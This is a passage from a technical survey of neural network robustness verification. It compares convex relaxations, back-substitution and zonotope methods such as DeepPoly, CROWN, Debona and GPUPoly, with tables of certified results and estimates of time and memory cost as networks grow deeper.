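(Neurify's place in the first group fits its later, ESIP-based code better than the published version.)

Dual methods face the same barrier. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. For ReLU and other common activations, even the dual of the unrelaxed problem has that value.

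To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. They measured robust error, the share of test images that some perturbation of at most ε can cause the network to misclassify. A verifier gives an upper bound on this error by counting every image that it fails to prove robust. The networks below classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

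| Training | ε | Range from exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish, so some of its results are ranges. Jovanović and colleagues list Wong and Kolter's method as equivalent to DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, so zonotopes should also give the results in the last column.

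The fourth column shows the most that better lines could achieve. On the normally trained network at ε = 0.02, the best relaxation lowers the bound from 35.11% to 26.41%, but the true error is at most 13.48%. Perfect slopes and hidden-layer bounds would therefore close only 35% to 40% of the gap between the original bound and the true error. This gap is much smaller for networks trained on relaxed bounds, because that training favours weights for which the relaxation is tight.

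In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation that each method could certify. This was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation for which an attack succeeded on normally and adversarially trained digit networks, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller on CIFAR-10. These figures are less precise than those in the table because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations and the experiment used only ten images from each dataset.

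### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that describe each ReLU's output using only its weighted sum z and the bounds on z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but describes the neuron's output in terms of all the values that feed into the sum. This uses each value's range, which the sum alone does not preserve.

In the running network, inequalities of this kind are enough to give the exact output range. Neuron a = ReLU(x1 + x2) can't exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. In the same way, b can't exceed 1 − x2. Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2. For the lower bound, d = ReLU(a − b) can't exceed a, because b is never negative. Then

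y = a + b − d ≥ b ≥ 0

The chord for a, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of two such limits, 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so whichever limit is smaller is always at least as tight as the chord.

The number of inequalities of this kind grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to search for the useful ones. On networks used to test the ERAN verifier, the paper's fast propagation algorithm proved more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

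Multi-neuron methods relax several neurons of a layer together. A joint relaxation of a and b could include a + b ≤ 2 directly, to reflect that the two neurons never both reach 2 at the same input. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes kPoly, which adds joint constraints to DeepPoly. PRIMA is a later verifier of this type. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) also lists cutting planes among the later approaches. These are extra linear inequalities that exclude points allowed by the relaxation but not by the network.

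Semidefinite programming can also get past the barrier, because it can represent interactions between the neurons of a layer. But Salman and colleagues point out that it isn't always tighter. For example, the ordinary linear relaxation gives better bounds if every layer has only one neuron.

Branching divides the problem into cases instead of changing the relaxation. Splitting neuron d in the running network gives one case in which d = a − b and y = 2b, and another in which d = 0 and y = a + b. Since y can't be negative in either case, one split raises the lower bound from −1 to its true value of 0. The upper bound takes more splits. If the verifier splits both a and b, the first layer is exactly linear in each of the four resulting cases, and y ≤ 2 follows in every case. The barrier still limits the bounds within each case, so it affects how many splits the verifier needs, but not whether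 the verifier can eventually prove the property.

### DeepPoly and DeepZ on trained networks

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on a digit classifier with six hidden layers and 610 hidden neurons. They used the first 100 test images, except those the network misclassified, and six perturbation sizes from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly proved the most properties, while DeepZ and Fast-Lin tied, as expected. Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly was more precise than all three competitors on every benchmark they tried, and that DeepZ can lose significant precision at larger perturbations.

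DeepPoly and DeepZ use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU, so differences in what they prove come from the lower lines and the resulting bounds on hidden neurons. Comparing them is therefore a fair test of adaptive slopes. DeepPoly was also the fastest of the four tools when each ran on a single thread, but speed depends on the code as well as the method.

DeepPoly has less of an advantage over DeepZ for sigmoid and tanh. If the input interval includes both negative and positive values, the two methods use the same pair of parallel lines. They differ only when the interval lies on one side of zero, where DeepPoly can use the chord as its lower line for positive inputs or as its upper line for negative inputs.

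### Tightness measured on one network

Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on a single convolutional digit classifier with normal training. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images it could certify against the perturbation size and used the area under the curve as a measure of tightness. They also trained a network of the same design with each relaxation and measured how many images it could certify at a perturbation of 0.3:

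| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic, with plain intervals at unstable neurons (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Adaptive slopes, with hidden bounds from interval arithmetic | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ, Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| Adaptive slopes (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Most of the gain in tightness comes from keeping dependencies at all. Parallel lines are about four times as tight as intervals by this measure, and adaptive slopes add another 12%. The hidden bounds matter more than the choice between parallel lines and adaptive slopes. When the hidden bounds are computed with interval arithmetic, adaptive slopes lose 36% of their tightness and become much looser than parallel lines with properly computed hidden bounds. Anyone who uses a faster method for the hidden bounds should therefore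 check how many proofs are lost.

The area depends on the network and its training, so figures from different networks aren't comparable. The ranking also holds on average. Jovanović and colleagues prove that one relaxation is always tighter for a few pairs, such as hBox and plain intervals, but for most pairs the order is only empirical.

The order is almost reversed in the last column, where the loosest relaxation gives the best result. Jovanović and colleagues show that a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well if training always found the best weights, so they attribute the reversal to optimisation. With adaptive slopes, a small change in the weights can switch a lower line from slope 0 to slope 1, which makes the training loss jump. Some relaxations are also very sensitive to changes in the weights, which makes the loss harder to minimise. The tightness column is therefore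 useful for choosing a relaxation to verify a finished network, but not for choosing one to use in training.

### Debona and Neurify

In *Debona*, Brix and Noll (2020) measured the effect of replacing a verifier's ESIP-style bounds with back-substitution and adaptive slopes. They started from Neurify, which keeps the lower and upper functions a constant distance apart. Debona 1.0 reimplements parts of Neurify with the same bounds, while Debona 1.1 lets the two functions have different slopes. In version 1.1, the lower line has slope 0 or 1, chosen by a rule like those of CROWN and DeepPoly.

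The most striking result is for a convolutional digit classifier with two convolutions. Brix and Noll tested 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 5 on what appears to be a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each image had a time limit of one hour:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 673 | 37 | 290 | 2.8 seconds |
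| Debona 1.0 | 674 | 37 | 289 | 5.9 seconds |
| Debona 1.1 | 865 | 37 | 98 | 5.2 seconds |

Debona 1.1 proved 192 more images robust than Neurify and took about twice as long. The two programs differ in both their bounds and their code, but Debona 1.0 helps to separate the effects. The new code accounts for only one of the additional proofs, so almost all of them come from the new bounds. The new code also accounts for the extra time, which Brix and Noll attribute to preprocessing the network. The times are averages over images that all three programs could decide, which needed almost no splitting.

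On fully connected networks, Brix and Noll allowed perturbations of up to 10. The next table gives the average width of the outputs before any splitting, and the number of images proved robust after splitting for up to an hour:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Width, Debona 1.0 | Width, Debona 1.1 | Reduction | Proved, 1.0 | Proved, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 12% | 227 | 227 |
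| 3 × 24 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 12% | 391 | 391 |
| 5 × 24 | 24.5 | 21.9 | 11% | 260 | 270 |
| 2 × 50 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 16% | 250 | 264 |
| 3 × 50 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20% | 268 | 301 |
| 2 × 512 | 227.6 | 171.5 | 25% | 17 | 59 |
| Convolutional | 21.5 | 14.6 | 32% | 674 | 865 |

With 24 neurons per layer, adaptive slopes narrow the bounds by about the same percentage for two, three and five hidden layers. With two hidden layers, the reduction grows from 12% to 25% as the number of neurons per layer increases. The comparison covers only a few networks, all trained separately, but it shows no sign that depth alone makes adaptive slopes more valuable.

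On the smallest networks, branching makes up for Debona 1.0's looser bounds, so it proves as many images robust as Debona 1.1. Tighter bounds still save time there, and across the fully connected networks Debona 1.1 took 18% to 87% less time than Debona 1.0. However, on the network with 512 neurons per layer, Debona 1.1 found 224 counterexamples, compared with 252 for Debona 1.0, probably because the new bounds changed its search order.

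Neurify's counts also need some caution, because Brix and Noll found bugs in its code. In two of their 7,000 analyses, it reported that no counterexample existed when one did.

### More recent measurements

These direct comparisons of parallel and adaptive lines date from 2018 to 2021. Two more recent papers measure related choices.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) replaces ReLUs with polynomials so that a network can run on encrypted data, and bounds how far the new network's outputs can differ from the original's. Its method can take hidden bounds from current verifiers, while an earlier method, ZonoPoly, has to compute them with zonotopes. On a fully connected digit classifier labelled 256 × 4, the new method's verified error was about 1.2 times smaller than ZonoPoly's. This fits the evidence that hidden bounds matter, but the comparison covers one network and compares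 whole methods, which may differ in other ways too.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses constrained zonotopes, whose error terms must also satisfy linear inequalities. Computing their exact bounds is slow, so the paper introduces a fast approximation. On 45 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, verification averaged 823.3 seconds with exact bounds and 1.0 second with the approximation. Both proved all 45 properties, so the extra precision didn't change the results.

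## Estimating time and memory as depth grows

With parallel lines, a forward pass and back-substitution give the same bounds, so the choice between them depends on time and memory. With adaptive slopes, back-substitution usually gives tighter bounds, and we need to know how much time and memory they take. In both cases we can make a fair estimate before running anything, because nearly all the work is matrix multiplication.

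### Passes and substitution steps

If a back-substitution pass means all the work for one target layer, a network with L hidden layers needs L + 1 passes, one for each hidden layer and one for the output. The number of substitution steps per pass rises from zero for the first hidden layer to L for the output, so the total is L(L + 1)/2, which grows quadratically with depth. Ten hidden layers, for example, take 11 passes and 55 steps. Kern and colleagues write that the number of passes grows quadratically with the number of layers, which is right about the cost, but the number of passes as defined here grows only linearly.

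In *Certified but Private*, a paper on proving robustness without revealing a network's weights, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) describe CROWN in the same way. An outer loop moves forward through the target layers, and an inner loop goes back from each one to the inputs. They say the running time grows as the square of the depth times the cube of the width. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) give the same formula for DeepPoly in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

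Skipping the back-substitution pass for a later layer saves more time. In a network with ten hidden layers, skipping the pass for the tenth layer saves nine steps, while skipping it for the second saves only one.

### Counting multiply-adds

Multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix takes pqr multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). Suppose the network has n0 inputs and L hidden layers, each with n neurons, of which u are unstable.

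**Back-substitution.** The pass for a hidden layer starts with an n × n matrix of coefficients. Crossing a ReLU layer only rescales the columns, which takes about n² operations. Crossing the weights multiplies two n × n matrices and takes n³, except at the first layer, where it takes n²n0. If n0 is close to n, the hidden layers need L(L − 1)/2 products of about n³ each, or roughly

n³L²/2

for one side, meaning either the lower or the upper bounds. The output pass adds L more steps, but its matrix has only one row per output, so it costs little. Adaptive slopes double the total, because the two sides no longer share their coefficients as they do with parallel lines.

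**Zonotopes and ESIP.** A zonotope pass multiplies each weight matrix by the generator matrix. After k hidden layers the generator matrix has n rows and n0 + ku columns, so crossing the next layer takes n²(n0 + ku) multiply-adds. Adding these up gives about

n²(L·n0 + uL²/2)

ESIP needs the same time and memory, since its equations have n0 coefficients per neuron and its error matrix has one column for each unstable neuron encountered so far.

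**Forward symbolic intervals.** These carry two functions of the inputs for each neuron and never add columns. The cost is about

2n²n0L

provided that the implementation is careful. Multiplying W⁺ and W⁻ separately by each function takes four dense products per layer. Two are enough if one multiplies W by the average of the two functions and |W| by half their difference, then adds and subtracts the results.

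Only forward symbolic intervals take time linear in depth. Forward methods that keep every error term take quadratic time, as back-substitution does. They are faster than back-substitution when the network has few inputs and few of its neurons are unstable (u much smaller than n).

The reason is that back-substitution and the zonotope pass compute the same matrices M_k, which give the effect of layer k's errors on a later target layer, in different orders. Each M_k has a row for every target neuron and a column for every neuron in layer k. A zonotope pass leaves out the columns of stable neurons, because they have no error. Back-substitution can't leave them out, since a stable active neuron still passes its coefficient back to earlier layers. But it can leave out the rows of stable target neurons, whose bounds need no tightening, and this reduces the time for one side to about n²uL²/2.

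Back-substitution requires choosing in advance which rows to leave out, so it first needs a set of bounds that take less computation. A zonotope pass identifies stable neurons as it moves through the layers.

### A network with ten hidden layers

Take L = 10, n = n0 = 1,000 and u = 200. Evaluating this network once takes about 10 million multiply-adds.

Back-substitution through the hidden layers takes 45 full-size matrix products, or 45 billion multiply-adds, per side. Back-substituting only the unstable rows reduces this to 9 billion per side. The zonotope takes 18 billion, half for the input columns and half for the error columns. If every neuron were unstable, the zonotope would take 54 billion. Each of the newest error columns has only one non-zero entry, and a pass that exploited this would take 45 billion, the same as one side of full back-substitution.

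The next table gives the totals in billions of multiply-adds for three depths, counting both sides of back-substitution:

| Method | 10 layers | 20 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward symbolic intervals | 18 | 38 | 78 |
| Zonotope or ESIP, 200 unstable per layer | 18 | 57 | 195 |
| Zonotope or ESIP, all unstable | 54 | 209 | 819 |
| Back-substitution, unstable rows only | 18 | 76 | 312 |
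| Back-substitution, all rows | 90 | 380 | 1,560 |

Three of the methods tie at ten layers only because of the numbers chosen. The zonotope's input and error columns require the same amount of computation when L = 2n0/u, which is 10 here. Most of the computation goes to the input columns in shallower networks and to the error columns in deeper ones.

The computation needed for each bound matters less when the input set has few dimensions. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On one of these networks, forward symbolic intervals need about 0.13 million multiply-adds and full back-substitution needs 2.6 million. Both counts are so small that the number of splits will matter more. Perturbing the brightness of an image also gives a low-dimensional problem, since one number describes the change regardless of the number of pixels.

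The weakest part of the estimate is u, which the table holds fixed. Bounds loosen with depth, so later layers usually have more unstable neurons. Interval arithmetic gives a quick upper limit on u, because any neuron stable under intervals is also stable under tighter bounds. Evaluating the network on sample inputs gives a quick lower limit, because a neuron that is positive at one input and negative at another is unstable under any valid bounds.

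### Cheaper bounds for the hidden layers

Most of the computation in back-substitution goes into bounding the hidden layers, but a verifier can bound those layers with other methods. The auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds, lets the user choose the method. Its backward mode is back-substitution, and its forward mode carries linear functions of the inputs from layer to layer. A user can run the backward mode for every layer, or use it only for the output and bound the hidden layers with the forward mode or interval arithmetic.

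A backward pass from D outputs costs about D times as much as one backpropagation through the network, the procedure that computes gradients in training. With ten outputs that is very little. For the network with ten hidden layers, the three choices compare as follows:

| Source of hidden bounds | Multiply-adds, both sides |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.2 billion |
| Forward mode | 18 billion |
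| Backward mode | 90 billion |

Interval arithmetic is about 400 times cheaper than full back-substitution, but on normally trained networks it can leave the verifier unable to prove anything. Müller and colleagues compared the two on their verifier GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's full back-substitution on a graphics processor (GPU). The alternative was CROWN-IBP, which takes the hidden bounds from intervals and runs one backward pass for the output. These are four of the ten fully connected and convolutional networks in the comparison, with median times per image:

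| Network | Training | Images | Proved, CROWN-IBP | Proved, GPUPoly | Time, CROWN-IBP | Time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 500 | Normal | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
| Digits, convolutional, 88,000 neurons | Normal | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 0.30 ms | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 230,000 neurons | DiffAI | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 | 0.90 ms | 4.54 ms |
| Digits, convolutional, 176,000 neurons | CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 0.19 ms | 2.92 ms |

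On the three normally trained networks, CROWN-IBP proved no properties, while GPUPoly proved 20,695. On the network in the last row, which was trained using CROWN-IBP's own bounds, GPUPoly proved only six more properties than CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP needs less computation, so it is worth trying first if the network's training minimised bounds of this kind, but it is probably a waste of time otherwise.

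### Memory

Memory grows differently from time. A back-substitution pass needs only the current matrix of coefficients, which has n² entries per side whatever the depth, along with the weights and a few numbers for each neuron. A zonotope pass keeps every column it has added, so its matrix grows to n(n0 + Lu) entries by the last hidden layer. Forward symbolic intervals need 2n·n0 entries.

None of this is a problem for the network with ten hidden layers. In single precision, which uses four bytes per number, back-substitution's matrix takes 4 MB per side and the zonotope's takes 12 MB at the end of the pass. Optimising the slopes takes more memory, because automatic differentiation normally stores the matrix from every step. With 45 steps, that is about 180 MB per side.

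Memory runs out at wide convolutional layers. If a classifier of 32 × 32 colour images has a layer of 50,000 neurons, and the earlier layers contain 20,000 unstable neurons, the generator matrix for that layer has 23,072 columns: 3,072 for the inputs and one for each unstable neuron. It takes about 4.6 GB in single precision. Computing the next layer, if it is equally wide, requires holding both the old matrix and the new one, which takes about 9.2 GB. Storing each coefficient as an interval to allow for rounding, as DeepZ does, doubles this to about 18 GB, more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used in their experiments.

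A dense back-substitution matrix between two layers of 50,000 neurons would be even larger, at 10 GB each for the lower and upper bounds. But its rows are independent, so a verifier can take them back to the inputs 1,000 at a time, using 0.2 GB for each bound. A zonotope is harder to divide. The verifier can process its columns in groups, since they are independent in a linear layer, but at every ReLU layer it has to add up the absolute values across all the columns before it can choose any slopes. It therefore has to store all the columns between layers.

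### Convolutional layers

The figure of 10 GB assumes that every neuron depends on every neuron in the earlier layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer. Müller and colleagues call the set of earlier neurons that can affect a target neuron its dependence set, and GPUPoly stores coefficients only for those. If the window is w neurons wide, crossing another convolutional layer with filter width f and stride s (the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs) makes it

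(w − 1)s + f

neurons wide. The window always includes all the channels, which are the separate feature maps that a convolutional layer computes.

As an example, suppose each layer has 32 × 32 positions and 48 channels, or 49,152 neurons, and each filter is 3 × 3 with stride 1. The window starts at width 1 and gains two positions with every layer:

| Layers back from the target | Window | Coefficients per row | Memory for all rows, one side |
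|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 432 | 0.08 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,200 | 0.24 GB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 5,808 | 1.1 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 21,168 | 4.2 GB |
| 16 | Whole layer | 49,152 | 9.7 GB |

The saving from convolutional sparsity is large at first and then disappears, so it is smallest in deep networks, where it would be most useful. It disappears sooner when layers have stride 2, because the window roughly doubles each time the pass crosses one.

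The time saving lasts longer because the filters stay small even when the window is large. With an 11 × 11 window, the next substitution step takes about 2.5 million multiply-adds per row, compared with 2.4 billion for a dense matrix.

Müller and colleagues also explain why back-substitution strains a GPU when ordinary training doesn't. Backpropagation starts from a single number, the training loss, while back-substitution starts from every neuron in every layer that needs bounds, and an intermediate convolutional layer can have thousands of times as many neurons as the output. They report that implementations built on standard GPU libraries ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly fits larger networks by dropping rows that turn out to be stable and processing the rest in groups. To protect against rounding errors, it stores coefficients as intervals, which doubles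 the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

### GPUPoly's runtimes

We can use an operation count to estimate how time will grow, but not how long each operation takes. For the digit classifier with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, full back-substitution needs about 4.5 billion multiply-adds to compute both lower and upper bounds. DeepPoly took 8.3 seconds on a 14-core processor, and GPUPoly took 9 milliseconds. Both proved the same properties. For the convolutional network with 88,000 neurons, the median time was 271 seconds with DeepPoly and 0.27 seconds with GPUPoly.

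Müller and colleagues also ran GPUPoly on residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and tried to verify those that each network classified correctly:

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Training | Perturbation | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 12 | 311,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 651 of 768 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
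| ResNetTiny | 12 | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 244 of 371 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

The paper's headline result is in the last row of the table, where GPUPoly proves robustness for a network with almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. That figure is a poor guide to how long a deep network usually takes to verify. ResNet18 took over 23,000 times as long after adversarial training as after DiffAI training, even though the perturbation was much smaller. DiffAI training leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can drop most matrix rows early. It also lowers accuracy, and the DiffAI-trained ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly.

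On the networks trained with DiffAI or CROWN-IBP, a minority of images took orders of magnitude longer than the median because their rows didn't drop out early. The mean is therefore a better basis for estimating the total time to verify thousands of images.

Depth alone explains little of the difference in running time in this table. Between the two adversarially trained networks, going from 12 to 18 layers should slightly more than double the number of substitution steps, but the time rose 34-fold. ResNet18 also has more neurons per layer, may have a larger share of unstable ones, and has matrices that are more likely to exceed the GPU's memory.

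### Measurements at different depths

A better test of depth holds the width fixed. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) does this for ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer. Its method, FROWN, tightens CROWN's bounds by optimising the lines, and the paper compares it with a linear-programming verifier (LP). The radius is the average size of perturbation that each method could certify, with every input free to change:

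| Layers | CROWN radius | FROWN radius | LP radius | FROWN time | LP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
| 8 | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.253 | 1.81 s | 4.19 s |
| 12 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.274 | 4.39 s | 9.46 s |

If time grew quadratically with depth, it would increase by a factor of 4 from four to eight layers and 2.25 from eight to twelve. FROWN's time grew by factors of 5.2 and 2.4, and the linear program's by 4.4 and 2.3. The matrices here are tiny, so the times mostly reflect the number of steps. The benefit of FROWN's extra work also grew with depth, from a radius 11% larger than CROWN's at four layers to one 25% larger at twelve.

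More recent figures point the same way. In 2025, Kouvaros and colleagues timed standard back-substitution on ResNet18 and ResNet34, with 50 properties for each network and changes in brightness as the perturbation. Their results table gives no unit of time, but the ratios are still useful:

| Size of brightness change | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 34,374 | 103,177 | 3.0 |
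| 10⁻³ | 23,347 | 74,598 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 16,056 | 52,851 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11,643 | 46,238 | 4.0 |

ResNet34 has 1.9 times as many layers as ResNet18, and 1.9 squared is 3.6, close to the middle of the measured ratios. The match is probably a little lucky, since the layers of a residual network differ in size and so their steps need different amounts of time and memory.

The input set can matter as much as depth. On TinyYOLO, an object detector with 14 layers, the time for 72 properties fell from 14,682 to 138 as the brightness change shrank from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. On ResNet34, shrinking the change from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ only halved the time. Kouvaros and colleagues observe that larger and deeper networks tend to have looser bounds, so the initial forward pass identifies fewer of their neurons as stable.

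In 2026, Zhong and colleagues timed CROWN on a single processor core. It took 0.22 seconds on one digit classifier and 0.44 seconds on another, both with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Judging by their parameter counts, the first has two hidden layers and the second has three. Based on the operation count, the second should take 3.3 times as long as the first, but it took only twice as long, so at this depth a fair part of the time must go on something other than the large matrix products. The times imply roughly 7 to 12 billion multiply-adds per second. At that rate, full back-substitution on the network with ten hidden layers would take 7 to 12 seconds on one core.

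### Transformers

Back-substitution compares less favourably on time and memory in transformers. Their self-attention layers let every position in a text draw on every other position, so a backward pass has to track coefficients for the whole text. One earlier method avoided this by computing bounds forward through self-attention and backward through the other layers.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes instead. Its verifier, DeepT, extends zonotopes to Euclidean and l₁ balls and adds steps for softmax and for products of two uncertain quantities. DeepT certified radii on average 28 times larger than the previous state of the art, and the paper reports that it scales well. For a ReLU network, a zonotope can't be tighter than back-substitution with the same parallel lines, so the gain probably comes from how DeepT handles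 attention and from keeping dependencies that earlier methods dropped.

DeepT's result may not extend to other zonotope methods in deep transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed a related type of set through a small synthetic transformer layer by layer. At a radius of 0.005, this method certified 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At a radius of 0.01, it certified none at either layer. The paper's alternative replaces the earlier layers with a single linear approximation, which keeps the number of error terms independent of depth and recovers certificates in the settings where the layer-by-layer method failed. However, it estimates the approximation's error from 30 perturbed inputs, which does not by itself guarantee a bound.

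Linear bounds can still be very fast on part of a transformer. On problems taken from GPT-2, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) reports 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per problem for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN, compared with median times of 10 to 22 seconds for its own semidefinite method. α-CROWN's time grows in proportion to its number of iterations, but extra iterations barely tightened its bounds here. In a test on 1,152 problems, running anywhere from 20 to 500 iterations changed the median ratio of the gap left by α-CROWN's bound to that left by the semidefinite bound by less than 0.1%.

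## Reducing the cost and recovering lost dependencies in deep networks

Full back-substitution spends most of its time computing bounds for the hidden layers, and a zonotope pass slows down as its error terms accumulate. Tracking fewer dependencies can make either method faster. Forward symbolic intervals are already fast, but they lose so many dependencies that it can be worth restoring some.

### Stopping a pass early

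The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop each back-substitution pass after a fixed number of steps and concretise with the numeric bounds of the layer it has reached. The total number of steps then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. In a network with 40 hidden layers, a limit of three steps reduces the matrix products for the hidden layers from 780 to 114 for each of the lower and upper bounds. The output pass has only a few rows, so it can still go all the way to the inputs.

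A shortened pass treats the neurons in the layer where it stops as independent. To see the effect on the running network, we can concretise the bounds on y at each point of the full pass, using slope 0 at ties as before:

| Variables in the expression | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| c and d | −2 | 3 |
| z3 and z4 | −2 | 3 |
| a and b | −1 | 4 |
| z1 and z2 | −1 | 4 |
| x1 and x2 | −1 | 3 |

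The lower bound improves once the pass has merged the two paths from neuron a. The upper bound gets worse at the same point, because rewriting z3 as a + b and letting a and b vary independently loses a cancellation. The upper bound started at 3 because an earlier pass had bounded z3 at the inputs, where x2 cancelled, and it recovers only when the current pass reaches the inputs too.

A verifier should therefore keep the tightest lower and upper bounds it has computed at any layer. A pass that stopped at a and b would then return [−1, 3] instead of [−1, 4]. Each extra concretisation takes about n² operations, compared with n³ for a substitution step. DeepPoly already keeps the tightest bounds in this way, as does Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS. Albool and Shoukry add that a split can restrict the interval of a deep neuron, and a bound concretised at that neuron's layer uses the restriction directly.

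Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the later steps contribute. They varied the maximum number of steps on eight image classifiers with six or nine layers, and averaged the width of the output intervals over images, perturbation sizes and outputs. The intervals became narrower as the limit rose, but each further step helped less than the one before. (They count the weights and the ReLUs of a layer as separate steps, so a full pass through a nine-layer network has 18.)

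This supports stopping early, but some proofs can be lost even when the average width barely increases. If a bound was only just tight enough to prove the property, widening it slightly can make the proof fail.

### Jumping over blocks

The same paper introduces BBPoly, a modified version of DeepPoly that lets a pass cross several layers in one step. BBPoly divides the network into blocks, usually of three layers. The pass for the last layer of a block first goes back one layer at a time to the start of the block. BBPoly stores the resulting linear bounds as a summary of the block, and later passes substitute the summary instead of going through the layers again. Once the summary is ready, BBPoly can delete the bounding lines inside the block to save memory.

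Summaries on their own divide the number of steps by a constant, so the time still grows with the square of the depth. BBPoly has two ways to make it grow linearly:

- **A limit on steps.** A jump over a block counts as one step, so a pass with a given limit reaches further back than it would one layer at a time.
- **Summaries over the inputs.** Each summary expresses the end of its block directly in terms of the network's inputs. A later pass then crosses only the layers of its own block before jumping to the inputs.

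The running network shows what a jump loses. A summary of the first layer gives z3 ≥ 0 and z4 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. When the output pass reaches z3 and z4, it substitutes these bounds:

y ≥ z3 − z4/2 − 1 ≥ −(x1 + x2)/4 − 3/2 ≥ −2

The ordinary pass gives −1. The summary already used the lower line of a for z3 and its upper line for z4, so the two coefficients of a could no longer merge. A jump therefore brings back the double use of a neuron that back-substitution was meant to prevent. This can happen to every neuron inside a block, but back-substitution still merges the paths through neurons between the target and the nearest summary.

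Zhong and colleagues compared BBPoly with DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of each dataset, without a limit on steps. The times are averages per image:

| Network | Perturbation | Proved, DeepPoly | Proved, block summaries | Proved, input summaries | Time, DeepPoly | Time, block summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 0.005 | 92 | 74 | 66 | 3.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 0.01 | 67 | 18 | 12 | 3.6 s | 3.2 s |
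| Digits, 6 × 500 | 0.02 | 89 | 82 | 82 | 8.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Digits, convolutional, 88,544 neurons | 0.14 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 139 s | 78 s |
| Digits, convolutional, 88,544 neurons | 0.16 | 28 | 10 | 6 | 149 s | 85 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 91 s | 42 s |

Block summaries roughly halved the running time on the large convolutional networks and usually lost few proofs. On the nine-layer network at a perturbation of 0.01, they saved about 12% of the time and lost almost three quarters of the proofs. They also lost many proofs on the larger digit network at 0.16, where DeepPoly itself was beginning to fail.

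Block size also affects precision. On the nine-layer network at 0.01, the analysis proved 18, 29 and 37 images robust with blocks of three, four and five layers, and took between 3.0 and 3.2 seconds per image in each case. The default of three is therefore not the best choice for every network.

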